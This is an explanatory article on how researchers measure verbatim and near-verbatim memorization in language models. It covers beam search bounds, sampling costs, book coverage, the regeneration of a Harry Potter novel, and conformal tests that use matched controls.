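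The other checks cover many more passages but only exact suffixes. Besides the Enron e-mails and *Winnie-the-Pooh*, Cooper and colleagues tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The search found 80% of the extractable suffixes for the model with 7 billion parameters, 85% for the one with 13 billion and 88% for the one with 32 billion, missing 14 to 19 suffixes for each. For Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* and Llama 2 70B, a version of the search that excludes distant paths found 93% and missed five.

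Measuring the share of near-verbatim probability mass that beam search recovers would require more sampling, but a feasible amount. Drawing 10,000 continuations for each of 100 passages would take 49 million token evaluations, as many as running beam search on about 48,000 passages. One modern graphics processor (GPU) could probably do this in hours for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Running time and memory

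The number of token evaluations is a good measure of the arithmetic required. Each token takes more computation when the preceding text is longer, because the model's attention layers use every earlier token. But for Llama 2 7B, Cooper and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens of context add only about 0.4% to the computation in the model's other layers. Running time also depends on other things, especially how much of the work the GPU can do in parallel.

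Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search all need 49 consecutive steps after the prefix, each with a fixed overhead that teacher forcing avoids. This overhead matters most for small models. For a model with 70 billion parameters, arithmetic takes most of the time, so running-time ratios are closer to token-count ratios.

After each cut, a beam search program also has to rearrange the cache to match the remaining paths, and the count doesn't include this work. Random draws don't need this step, and they are independent of one another, so a tester can split them among many machines or make them at different times.

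Memory limits how many passages a GPU can process at once. With 16-bit numbers, the key-value cache of Llama 2 7B takes about half a megabyte per token, so one path of 100 tokens takes about 50 megabytes and 20 separate copies take about a gigabyte. In experiments with Llama 2 7B and 13B, Cooper and colleagues processed 200 passages at a time with teacher forcing or greedy decoding but only ten with beam search. Beam search kept 20 paths per passage, so the GPU still handled 200 sequences at once. Twenty simultaneous Monte Carlo draws need about as much memory as 20 paths, but a tester with less memory can make the draws one at a time.

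### Stopping early

The version of beam search that excludes distant paths can stop early if no remaining path could match. If this happens after three steps, it uses at most 50 + 3 × 20 = 110 token evaluations, only slightly more than greedy decoding. The time saved is often smaller, because a batch takes as long as its slowest passage. For Llama 2 70B on *Winnie-the-Pooh*, this version was about 10% faster than ordinary beam search at a tolerance of five edits. The saving should be larger for less memorized texts, since more passages would stop early.

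A tester can apply the same check to each draw in sampling, although Cooper and colleagues write that sampling has no comparable way to stop early. Abandoning a draw once it can no longer end within the tolerance doesn't change the estimate, because the draw would count as a miss anyway. If the average draw ends after ten processed tokens, 3,000 draws require 30,050 token evaluations instead of 147,050. This would reduce beam search's advantage for text that the model has not memorized. As with beam search, the tester would have to choose the distance and the largest tolerance in advance.

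### Differences between runs of the same search

Beam search makes no random choices, but its results can vary slightly because rounding can depend on the batch size, hardware and software. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, beam search found the exact suffix extractable in 1.22% of passages, compared with 1.21% for teacher forcing. Beam search could never find more than teacher forcing if both methods used identical probabilities.

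Most of these differences are tiny, but some can grow during the search. If two paths are nearly tied for the last place in the beam, rounding can determine which one the search keeps. The bound can then change by as much as the probability of the dropped path. To repeat a result exactly, a tester should keep the search settings, batch size, hardware and software the same.

### Access to the model

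The three methods need different information from the model:

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Generated text, and the decoding settings behind it |
| Teacher forcing | The model's scores at each position of a text that the tester supplies |
| k-CBS | The 40 likeliest next tokens and their probabilities after any partial continuation that the tester chooses |

A tester who can download a model's weights can use all three. Commercial interfaces offer less, and what they offer varies from model to model.

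OpenAI's now-archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the log-probabilities of each generated token and of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 tokens per position worked with GPT-4.1 nano. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, says only that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

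With 20 tokens instead of the 40 that k-CBS uses, the tester can still compute a valid lower bound. The tester cannot rescale the probabilities exactly without knowing the total for all 40, but leaving them unscaled can only lower the bound.

The larger obstacle is that the search has to continue from the partial texts it selects. Each path needs a separate request at each step, which makes 981 requests for one passage. If the service processes the whole text again each time, the number of token evaluations rises from 1,030 to 73,550. Some services also reject requests to continue a partial text. According to the *Model Migration Guide* for developers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return an error if the developer supplies the beginning of the model's reply.

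In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Google's Gemini models through an OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that this interface did not yet support them, but did not address Google's own interface.

Sampling works with any of these services, but the tester may not control the decoding scheme. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, lists temperature, top-p (nucleus sampling) and top-k as settings that have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. The estimate then applies to the provider's settings, and comparing it with a study that used *k* = 40 could be misleading.

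Watermarks may break the confidence intervals' assumption that repeated draws are independent samples from the model's usual distribution. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as AI-generated, and it is commonly added by influencing the choice of tokens. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 state that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries one.

The price of sampling through a commercial interface depends on the number of draws. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If each draw uses 50 input tokens and 50 output tokens, excluding any reasoning tokens, 3,000 draws cost $4.50 and 100,000 draws cost $150. Repeating this for 10,000 passages would cost $45,000 at 3,000 draws per passage and $1.5 million at 100,000.

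## From single passages to a corpus or a whole book

At those prices, one draw for each of the 10,000 passages would cost only $15. A single draw reveals almost nothing about a passage, but 10,000 of them can give a good estimate of an average. The amount of computation a tester needs therefore depends on which of three totals the tester wants:

- The average near-verbatim mass of a corpus is the sum of the passages' masses divided by the number of passages. It is the chance of a near match when someone picks a passage at random and prompts the model once with its prefix.
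- The extraction rate is the share of passages whose mass reaches the extraction threshold. A passage with a mass of 0.001 counts as much as one with a mass of 0.9.
- Coverage is the share of one document's characters that lie in at least one target suffix above the threshold.

### Average mass from single draws

If the average near-verbatim mass is 0.005, drawing one sample for each of 10,000 passages produces about 50 hits. The fraction of samples that are hits is an unbiased estimate of the average. Its standard error is at most √(0.005 × 0.995/10,000), or about 0.0007, which is 14% of the average. Sampling takes 990,000 token evaluations, while k-CBS takes 10.3 million for the same passages and gives only a lower bound on the average.

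When the passages are a random sample from a larger corpus, testing more passages usually helps more than making more draws for the same ones. Suppose 1% of the passages in a corpus each have a mass of 0.5 and the rest have none. With 990,000 token evaluations, a tester can make one draw for each of 10,000 passages, which gives a relative error of 14%. The same number of evaluations allows 20 draws for each of 961 passages, which gives a relative error of 33%. Even knowing the exact masses of those 961 passages would leave an error of 32%, because the sample would contain only about ten memorized passages, and that number varies a lot by chance.

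The average mass only loosely constrains the extraction rate. With an average of 0.005 and a threshold of 0.001, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 100%. It is 100% if every passage has a mass of 0.005, and about 0.4% if 0.4% of passages have a mass of 1 and the rest are just below the threshold. Single draws cannot distinguish these cases, because a randomly chosen passage produces a hit with probability 0.005 in both.

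Single draws also don't identify the passages most at risk. If every passage has a mass of 0.005, the 50 that produce hits are no more extractable than the others. A second draw for each passage helps distinguish uniform masses from uneven ones. In the corpus where 1% of passages have a mass of 0.5, about 25 of 10,000 passages would produce two hits. If all the masses were 0.005, probably none would.

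A tester who has already run beam search on every passage can correct the average with the combined estimate described earlier, using one draw per passage. The tester counts only the matches that the search did not return and adds their share of all draws to the average lower bound. If the search missed 0.0005 of an average of 0.005, the result has a relative error of about 4.5%. The draws can reuse the processed prefixes, so they add less than 5% to the search's computation.

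### Errors in the extraction rate

Beam search gives a lower bound on each passage's extraction probability. For a given threshold and matching rule, it can therefore underestimate the extraction rate among the tested passages but not overestimate it, apart from rounding errors.

A rate based on random samples can be too high or too low. Suppose the tester makes 20 draws per passage, so a single hit is enough to count the passage as extractable. If every passage had a mass of 0.0005, the true rate would be zero, but the tester would report about 1%. If every passage had a mass of 0.002, the true rate would be 100%, but the tester would report about 4%.

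More draws reduce these errors without removing them. With 10,000 draws, a passage needs ten hits to reach the threshold. A passage with a mass of 0.0009 reaches it 41% of the time, and one with a mass of 0.0011 misses it 34% of the time. The two kinds of error cancel out only if similar numbers of passages lie just above and just below the threshold, which the tester does not know in advance.

### OLMo 2 on Wikipedia

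In their study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia articles from the training data of OLMo 2. They ran k-CBS with the usual settings and accepted continuations within a Levenshtein distance of 5. For the model with 32 billion parameters, they found these rates:

| Method | Accepted continuations | Extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Exact only | 0.61% |
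| k-CBS | Exact only | 1.42% |
| Teacher forcing | Exact only | 1.61% |
| Greedy decoding | Up to five edits | 1.62% |
| k-CBS | Up to five edits | 2.57% |

In the paper's main comparison, counting near matches raises the extraction rate from 1.42% to 2.57%, an increase of about 80%. But the 1.42% is too low, because it counts only the exact suffixes that beam search found, and the search discarded some. Compared with the 1.61% from teacher forcing, the increase is about 60%. Adding the exact suffixes that the search missed would bring the 2.57% to at most about 2.76%. The search may also have missed passages that are extractable only through near matches, but how many is unknown.

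Allowing five edits under greedy decoding gives almost the same rate as teacher forcing does for exact suffixes, though not necessarily for the same passages. A tester with limited compute can therefore recover much of the difference between 0.61% and 2.57% by running both tests and counting every passage that either one finds.

If the 10,000 articles are a random sample, the rate of 2.57% has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. This rate is for the openings of articles, which often follow a template, and later paragraphs could have a different rate. Each article counts once, whatever its length. For articles created after the training data was collected, the rates stayed close to zero.

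### Passages with a verbatim probability of zero

Cooper and colleagues tested the three Llama 2 models on 13,390 overlapping passages of *The Great Gatsby*, using the version of beam search that excludes distant paths. Larger models had many more extractable passages, including many that a test for exact matches would miss:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable with up to five edits | 240 | 535 | 4,324 |
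| Share of all passages | 1.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Extractable only because near matches count | 76 | 208 | 1,606 |

Of the 1,606 passages in the last row for the largest model, 1,289 have a verbatim probability of zero. Many of the 1,606 are far above the threshold. Their average near-verbatim mass is 0.086, and the highest is 0.863.

Under top-k decoding with k = 40, a passage can have a verbatim probability of zero and still be highly extractable as a near match. If one token of a 50-token suffix falls outside the top 40, the exact suffix cannot be generated, even if the other 49 tokens each have a probability close to 1. A suffix that replaces only the excluded token can still be very likely.

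In the passage with a mass of 0.863, for example, the copy of the novel in Books3, the collection of pirated books that Meta used for training, has the misprint "whe Daisy" instead of "when Daisy". Llama 2 70B corrects it. One continuation with the correct word has a probability of 0.628 by itself, while the exact suffix has zero, most likely because the misprint is outside the top 40 tokens. In another passage, the Books3 copy has a space after a dash, and the model leaves out the space. The near-verbatim mass is 0.822, and the exact suffix again has zero.

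Some of the 1,289 zeros may occur because beam search dropped the exact suffix, since the counts rely on the verbatim probabilities that the search found. The search missed 86 extractable suffixes for this model, so up to about 86 of the 1,606 passages may be extractable verbatim after all. Others may have a small verbatim probability instead of none.

Near matches also add probability to passages that already pass the exact test. For the largest model, they add at least 0.1 to the mass of 12.7% of all passages in the novel, or 39% of the extractable ones. (The paper's main text gives 32.9% for the latter, but an appendix table gives 39.2%, which agrees with the other counts.) In *Orlando*, a passage that Virginia Woolf quotes from the essayist Joseph Addison has a verbatim probability of 0.000746, just below the threshold. Allowing for differences in punctuation raises its mass to 0.408,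 more than 500 times the verbatim probability.

Passages that a small model reproduces only with small differences are often extractable verbatim from a larger one. Of the 76 such passages for Llama 2 7B, 31 are extractable verbatim from the 13B model. Of the 208 for the 13B model, 106 are extractable verbatim from the 70B model. The larger models also reproduce the same passages more reliably. For *Gatsby* passages that are extractable from all three models, the median near-verbatim mass rises from 0.037 for the 7B model to 0.693 for the 70B model.

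### The verbatim share

The verbatim share is a passage's verbatim probability divided by its near-verbatim mass. For Llama 1 13B on the "careless people" passage, this share is 20%, so four out of five near-verbatim reproductions differ slightly from the book.

If this share were similar everywhere, a tester could run teacher forcing and multiply the result by a constant. The experiments rule this out. Cooper and colleagues found three different patterns:

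- For Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, the median share is 27.5% for the 7B model and falls as models grow. Among passages that first become extractable with the 70B model, the median is 12.9%.
- For OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, the median is only 0.03% for the 7B model and rises slightly with size.
- For Pythia on Enron e-mails, the median rises steeply, from 4.7% for the 1B model to 38.8%, 49.8% and finally 61.9% for the 12B model.

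The median falls for *Gatsby* because the 70B model has thousands of additional extractable passages, many of them with little or no verbatim probability. The fall does not mean that the larger model has memorized less strongly the passages that the smaller models had also memorized. Nearly half of the extractable passages for OLMo 2 7B have a share of zero, so its median of 0.03% is at the edge of that group, and a slightly different set of passages could move it considerably.

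The measured shares can be too high or too low. If beam search misses some near matches, the denominator is too small and the share is too high. If it misses the exact suffix, the share comes out as zero. We can remove the second error by taking the numerator from teacher forcing and adding the exact suffix to the denominator if the search missed it.

The e-mail results come from the first 100 tokens of 10,000 different Enron messages. A comparison of two models of similar size shows how much the effect of near matches depends on the model and the text:

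| | Pythia 12B on Enron | OLMo 2 13B on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, exact | 3.84% | 0.33% |
| Teacher forcing, exact | 6.52% | 1.02% |
| k-CBS, up to five edits | 7.80% | 1.88% |

Near matches raise the extraction rate by about 20% for Pythia and 84% for OLMo 2. Repetition in the training data may explain part of the difference. The Enron collection contains many duplicate messages, and the Pile includes them all. Seeing the same words many times could teach a model one exact version. *Gatsby* exists in many editions with different punctuation and spelling, which could teach a model several versions. Cooper and colleagues suggest duplication and multiple editions as possible influences but did not test them.

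### Overlapping windows and coverage

A model can memorize an entire book without noticeably raising the extraction rate for a corpus. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, which contains nearly 200,000 books. If the books were equally long, that rate would fit a model that had memorized 0.6% of every book, or one that had memorized about 1,200 books completely and nothing else. Each book is such a small part of the corpus that memorizing all of it would barely change the average.

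To measure one book, Cooper and colleagues moved a window along its text:

1. Start at the first character and take enough text for 100 tokens.
2. Use the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the last 50 as the target suffix, and compute the verbatim probability by teacher forcing.
3. Move forward ten characters and repeat until the end of the book.
4. Mark every character that lies in at least one suffix whose probability reaches the threshold.

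Coverage is the number of marked characters divided by the length of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows, or one every 10 characters. The later study of near-verbatim extraction started a window every 20 characters, which gives about half as many.

The windows overlap because a small shift in the boundary between prefix and suffix can greatly change the result, as in the example of the unlikely first token. Testing many boundaries gives each part of the book several chances to be extracted.

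Coverage and the extraction rate over the same windows can differ widely. A 50-token suffix has roughly 200 characters, so if windows start every 10 characters, each character lies in about 20 suffixes. Suppose 270 of 27,000 windows are extractable, a rate of 1%. If these windows are consecutive, their suffixes cover 2,890 characters, or about 1% of the book. If none of the suffixes overlap, they cover 54,000 characters, or 20%.

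Smaller steps between windows can raise coverage even if the extraction rate stays the same, so results from studies with different step sizes are not directly comparable.

The threshold matters as well. The table shows coverage for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its use of their books:

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
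|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* is about 96.3%. Cooper and colleagues have since calculated coverage at much lower thresholds, which they set by comparison with unseen text. All three models trained on Books3, so having a book in the training data does not determine how much of it a model will memorize.

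With both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books in the study and above 10% for many others. The researchers sampled half of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors in the lawsuit, so the overall distribution does not represent Books3.

Coverage also depends on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Llama 3.1 70B, it rises from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Coverage includes text that the book's author did not write, such as copyright notices and quotations from other works, which a model may have learned from other sources.

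### Coverage from random samples

Small samples distort coverage more than the extraction rate, because one false positive among 20 overlapping suffixes is enough to mark a character as covered. Suppose every window has a mass of 0.0005, half the threshold, so true coverage is zero. If the tester makes 20 draws per window, each window has a 1% chance of a hit. A character in 20 suffixes then has an 18% chance of being marked, and the tester would report coverage of about 18%. Lower bounds from beam search avoid this problem, since they can only underestimate coverage.

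Cooper criticizes the coverage measure in the 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which pools random outputs in a similar way. The paper fine-tuned three models on novels and tested them on other books. For each excerpt of roughly 300 to 500 words, the model received a plot summary and generated 100 outputs. A word in the book counts as covered if any output contains it in a run of at least five matching words. The highest coverage scores were between 85% and 90%.

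A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. If a phrase appears in just one output but six times in the book, all six places count as covered. The measure therefore gives the same weight to a phrase that the model produces once in 30,000 outputs as to one that it produces every time, and additional outputs can raise the result but never lower it. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. These matches are much stronger evidence than the coverage figure.

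### Regenerating *Harry Potter*

High coverage means that a model can reproduce many separate pieces of a book when it receives the true text before each piece. To find out whether a model could produce a whole book from its opening words, Cooper and colleagues used ordinary beam search with Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

1. They gave the model the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the first line.
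2. A beam search of width 8 generated the next 50 tokens, and the program kept only the most likely continuation.
3. The program added these tokens to the prompt and ran the search again.
4. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest 50 each time it added 50 new ones.
5. At the ends of chapters, the model tended to produce an end-of-text token. The program replaced this with the heading of the next chapter, such as "CHAPTER THREE".

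The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. After minor formatting clean-up, its similarity to the original was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics, although the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Apart from the six opening tokens and the chapter headings, the model's only input was its own earlier output.

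Unlike k-CBS, this regeneration with beam search keeps only one continuation at each step, because its purpose is to produce text, not to measure a probability. It also never returns to the true text, whereas k-CBS starts from the true text again for every passage.

Ordinary sampling can be unlikely to produce the book even when the regeneration succeeds. The novel has about 77,000 words, so the procedure takes roughly 2,000 steps. If sampling reproduced each 50-token piece with 90% probability, the probability of reproducing all 2,000 would be 0.9²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁹². Even at 99.9% per piece, it would be only 14%. Beam search can still produce the whole book every time if it ranks the correct continuation first at each step.

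High coverage does not guarantee that regeneration will work, either. Each window in the coverage test starts with a correct prefix, so a mistake in one window has no effect on the next. During regeneration, a mistake becomes part of the prompt and can lead the model away from the book, so a failed attempt might mean only that the model made an early mistake. But regeneration also gives the model up to 3,000 tokens of context instead of 50, which can make the correct continuation much more likely.

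Cooper and colleagues chose a book and a model with exceptionally high coverage, and tried a few search settings and openings. They present the result as proof that such a regeneration is possible, not as an estimate of how often it would succeed with other books.

The coverage test would be a poor way to copy a book. Someone would need about half of the text to use as prefixes, might need 1,000 attempts to obtain each suffix at the threshold, and wouldn't know which output was correct. Regeneration needs only a few words of the original. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) reports that a different procedure produced nearly verbatim copies of the first Harry Potter book and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model.

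## Telling memorized text from predictable text

If a model generates a nearly complete copy of a novel, there is no reasonable doubt that it memorized the novel. One matching passage is weaker evidence, because a model can also give a high probability to text outside its training data. Random sampling and beam search both estimate how likely a match is, but neither shows whether the model memorized the text or the text is just predictable. To distinguish the two, the tester has to run the same procedure on comparable text that the model never trained on.

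### High probability without memorization

Some text is easy to predict. A model given "1, 2, 3, 4" will almost certainly continue counting, whether or not that sequence was in its training data.

A model can also reproduce a passage because the prompt contains it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data and 3,000 newer articles. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the newer ones exactly. Someone who tested only the training passages could have mistaken copying from the prompt for extraction.

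The same problem affects a serious extraction method. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a sentence as memorized if a program can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues relaxed this slightly and accepted any shorter prompt that gave the sentence's tokens an average (geometric-mean) probability of at least 90%. For Llama 2 13B, they found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Passing this test therefore doesn't prove that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

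Cooper suspects that some of the five-word matches counted in the fine-tuning study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* came from the prompts rather than memorization. The prompts contained plot summaries about half as long as the excerpts, with events in the original order. The study discounted five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a short phrase from words scattered through the summary. Without the same test on unseen books, nobody can tell how many matches arose this way. Cooper published the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases asked about citing the study.

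Allowing near matches raises the probability of a match for all text, memorized or not. Allowing five edits lets only a tenth of the tokens in a 50-token suffix be wrong, but half of those in a 10-token suffix.

### Matched controls

Matched controls show how often a procedure finds matches when memorization is impossible. They should have the same source, format and length as the tested passages, and the tester should select them in the same way. For Wikipedia, articles written after the model's training cutoff are a natural choice.

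The tester must also score the training passages and the controls with the same model, decoding scheme, prefix length, edit tolerance, and beam width or number of draws. If a tester scored the training passages by teacher forcing and the controls by beam search, the controls would score too low, because beam search drops some exact suffixes.

In their study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues ran k-CBS on 5,000 Wikipedia passages newer than OLMo 2's training data. The extraction rate stayed close to zero for all three model sizes and every tolerance from zero to five edits. Predictability can therefore explain very little of the 2.57% rate for training passages with the largest model. (Even if none of the 5,000 controls had passed, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 0.06%.)

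This comparison supports the usual extraction threshold of 0.001 for 50-token Wikipedia suffixes. It does not show what the threshold should be for other lengths, models or kinds of text.

### The conformal test

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use controls to set the threshold itself. Their method is a conformal test, which relies on the ranks of the scores and makes no assumption about their distribution:

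1. Fix the model, the decoding scheme, the prompts and the score in advance. The score can be the verbatim probability, a beam-search bound or a share of hits.
2. Select N controls at random and score them.
3. Choose a false-positive rate α, the acceptable chance of calling a passage memorized when it was not in the training data.
4. Compute α(N + 1), round it down to a whole number K, and take the Kth-highest control score as the threshold.
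5. Score the tested passages in the same way, and claim memorization only for those strictly above the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 controls and α is 10%. Then K = 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the second-highest control score is the threshold. If the three highest control scores are 0.004, 0.0006 and 0.0001, and the other 16 are zero, the threshold is 0.0006. Each tested passage also has a p-value, which is one plus the number of controls that score at least as high, divided by N + 1:

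| Passage | Score | Controls at least as high | p-value | Claim memorization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | yes |
| B | 0.0008 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | yes |
| C | 0.0006 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | no |
| D | 0 | 19 | 20/20 = 100% | no |

A fixed threshold of 0.001 would have missed passage B and wrongly accepted the control that scored 0.004.

If a new passage is not in the training data and the tester selects it in the same way as the controls, its score is another draw from the same distribution as theirs. It is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The probability that it lands in the top two, which is the false-positive rate, is 2/20, or 10%. Ties count against the passage, which can only lower this rate.

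The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 19 controls, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 1/20, or 5%. At α = 1%, K would be zero, so the tester could never claim memorization. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

The guarantee holds even when the scores are inaccurate. A beam search that misses half the mass still gives a valid test, though it may support fewer claims of memorization. Even 20 random draws per passage can be enough. If three of 5,000 controls produce one hit each and the rest produce none, a tested passage with one hit has a p-value of 4/5,001, or 0.08%. That hit is almost no help in judging whether the passage's mass is above 0.001, but it is good evidence of memorization.

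The guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, the threshold's true false-positive rate lies between 0.03% and 0.20% for 95% of such sets. The guarantee also applies to one passage at a time, so a tester who checks 10,000 passages from outside the training data should expect to falsely label about ten as memorized. A passage below the threshold may still be memorized, since another prompt might lead the model to produce it.

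### Short and long suffixes

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. All had 50-token prefixes, with suffixes of either 10 or 50 tokens:

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
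| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold for verbatim probability at α = 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus α | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the test can guarantee for greedy decoding, where the only scores are 0 and 1. For 10-token suffixes, the floor is 24% of the rate for training text, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. For 50-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced only one control, an article that contained text from before the training cutoff.

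With even shorter suffixes, greedy rates are almost no evidence of memorization. When the suffix was a single token, the model matched 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls.

The last two rows use verbatim probabilities from teacher forcing. A 10-token suffix is often so predictable that it needs a probability above 95% to stand out. Unseen 50-token suffixes almost never have a substantial probability, so a much lower probability is unusual for them. Longer suffixes therefore match less often but support more claims of memorization.

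The usual threshold of 0.001 is cautious for this model and text, because it is more than 100 times higher than the threshold for 50 tokens. At the lower threshold, it takes about 340,000 draws to have a 95% chance of sampling a suffix. Beam search can return even less likely continuations, but a tester using a threshold this low has to turn off or adjust the rule that stops k-CBS once it cannot reach 0.001.

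Imperfect controls can make the threshold too high or too low. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and most of them scored very high, which made the test too cautious. Removing all 12 raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest possible false-positive rate, 0.02%. Controls that are less predictable than the tested passages set the threshold too low, so the real false-positive rate can exceed α.

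Sometimes no close match exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use recent mysteries by other authors or general English prose for comparison, and report that choice with the result.

### Thresholds for whole books

For books, Cooper and colleagues paired four titles from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They scored overlapping windows by teacher forcing, as in the earlier coverage studies. The threshold was the highest score of any passage in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they found:

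| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |

A threshold of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is stricter than it looks, because it requires a geometric mean probability of 38% per token, compared with 87% for the usual threshold of 0.001. No 50-token suffix of Dan Brown's own prose in *The Secret of Secrets* had a probability above 10⁻²¹.

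The researchers first had to remove quotations from the control books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. One such passage could have pushed the threshold close to 1. The researchers used Claude to search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before removing it. They left quotations in the older books, and those quotations still count towards coverage.

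This comparison has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent draws. Another new book by the same author might contain a more predictable passage and give a higher threshold. But the results do not depend heavily on the exact threshold. With thresholds 100,000 times higher, coverage is still 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The procedure does not flag every book in the training data. The model trained on *Killer Instinct*, but only one window from that book scored above the threshold.

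Even the highest of these thresholds is too low to test by sampling. At a thousand draws per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of drawing a sequence with probability 10⁻²¹ at least once.

### Exact scores and beam-search bounds for *The Da Vinci Code*

Cooper and colleagues also tested *The Da Vinci Code* with the version of k-CBS that excludes distant paths, allowing up to five edits. They compared its coverage with the exact verbatim scores at two cut-offs: the calibrated threshold, and the probability needed for a 95% chance of success within 100,000 attempts, which is about 0.00003.

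| | Exact match, by teacher forcing | Up to five edits, by beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Coverage at the calibrated threshold | 68.5% | 51.5% |

Counting near matches adds a lot of coverage among the likelier passages, which beam search usually finds. At the calibrated threshold, however, beam search finds less near-match coverage than the 68.5% measured for exact matches alone. Every exact match is also a near match, so true near-verbatim coverage at this threshold must be at least 68.5%. Beam search underestimates it by at least 17 percentage points because it discards many of the unlikely paths.

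Teacher forcing is essential for very low thresholds. If the tester also counts near matches and adds any exact suffixes that the search missed, the combined score needs its own threshold, because near matches can raise the controls' scores too. For *The Hunger Games*, allowing near matches raised the threshold from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁶.

### Memorized versus extractable

A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ can be strong evidence of memorization, but nobody will ever obtain it by sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a passage should count as "extractably memorized" only if it meets two conditions:

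- Its score is above the threshold from matched controls.
- A fixed procedure can produce it within a realistic number of attempts, with a chosen probability of success.

With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage and a 95% chance of success, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable verbatim. Another 56.2% is memorized but not extractable by sampling within that limit. The limit is illustrative and generous, since someone trying to copy a book would probably give up much sooner.

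The second condition does not require random sampling. Beam search can output text that sampling almost never would, because it keeps the highest-ranked continuations even when their probabilities are small. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a suffix is the model's first choice, with a probability of 70%. Sampling would need about 170 million draws for a 95% chance of producing the suffix, but greedy decoding produces it on the first attempt.

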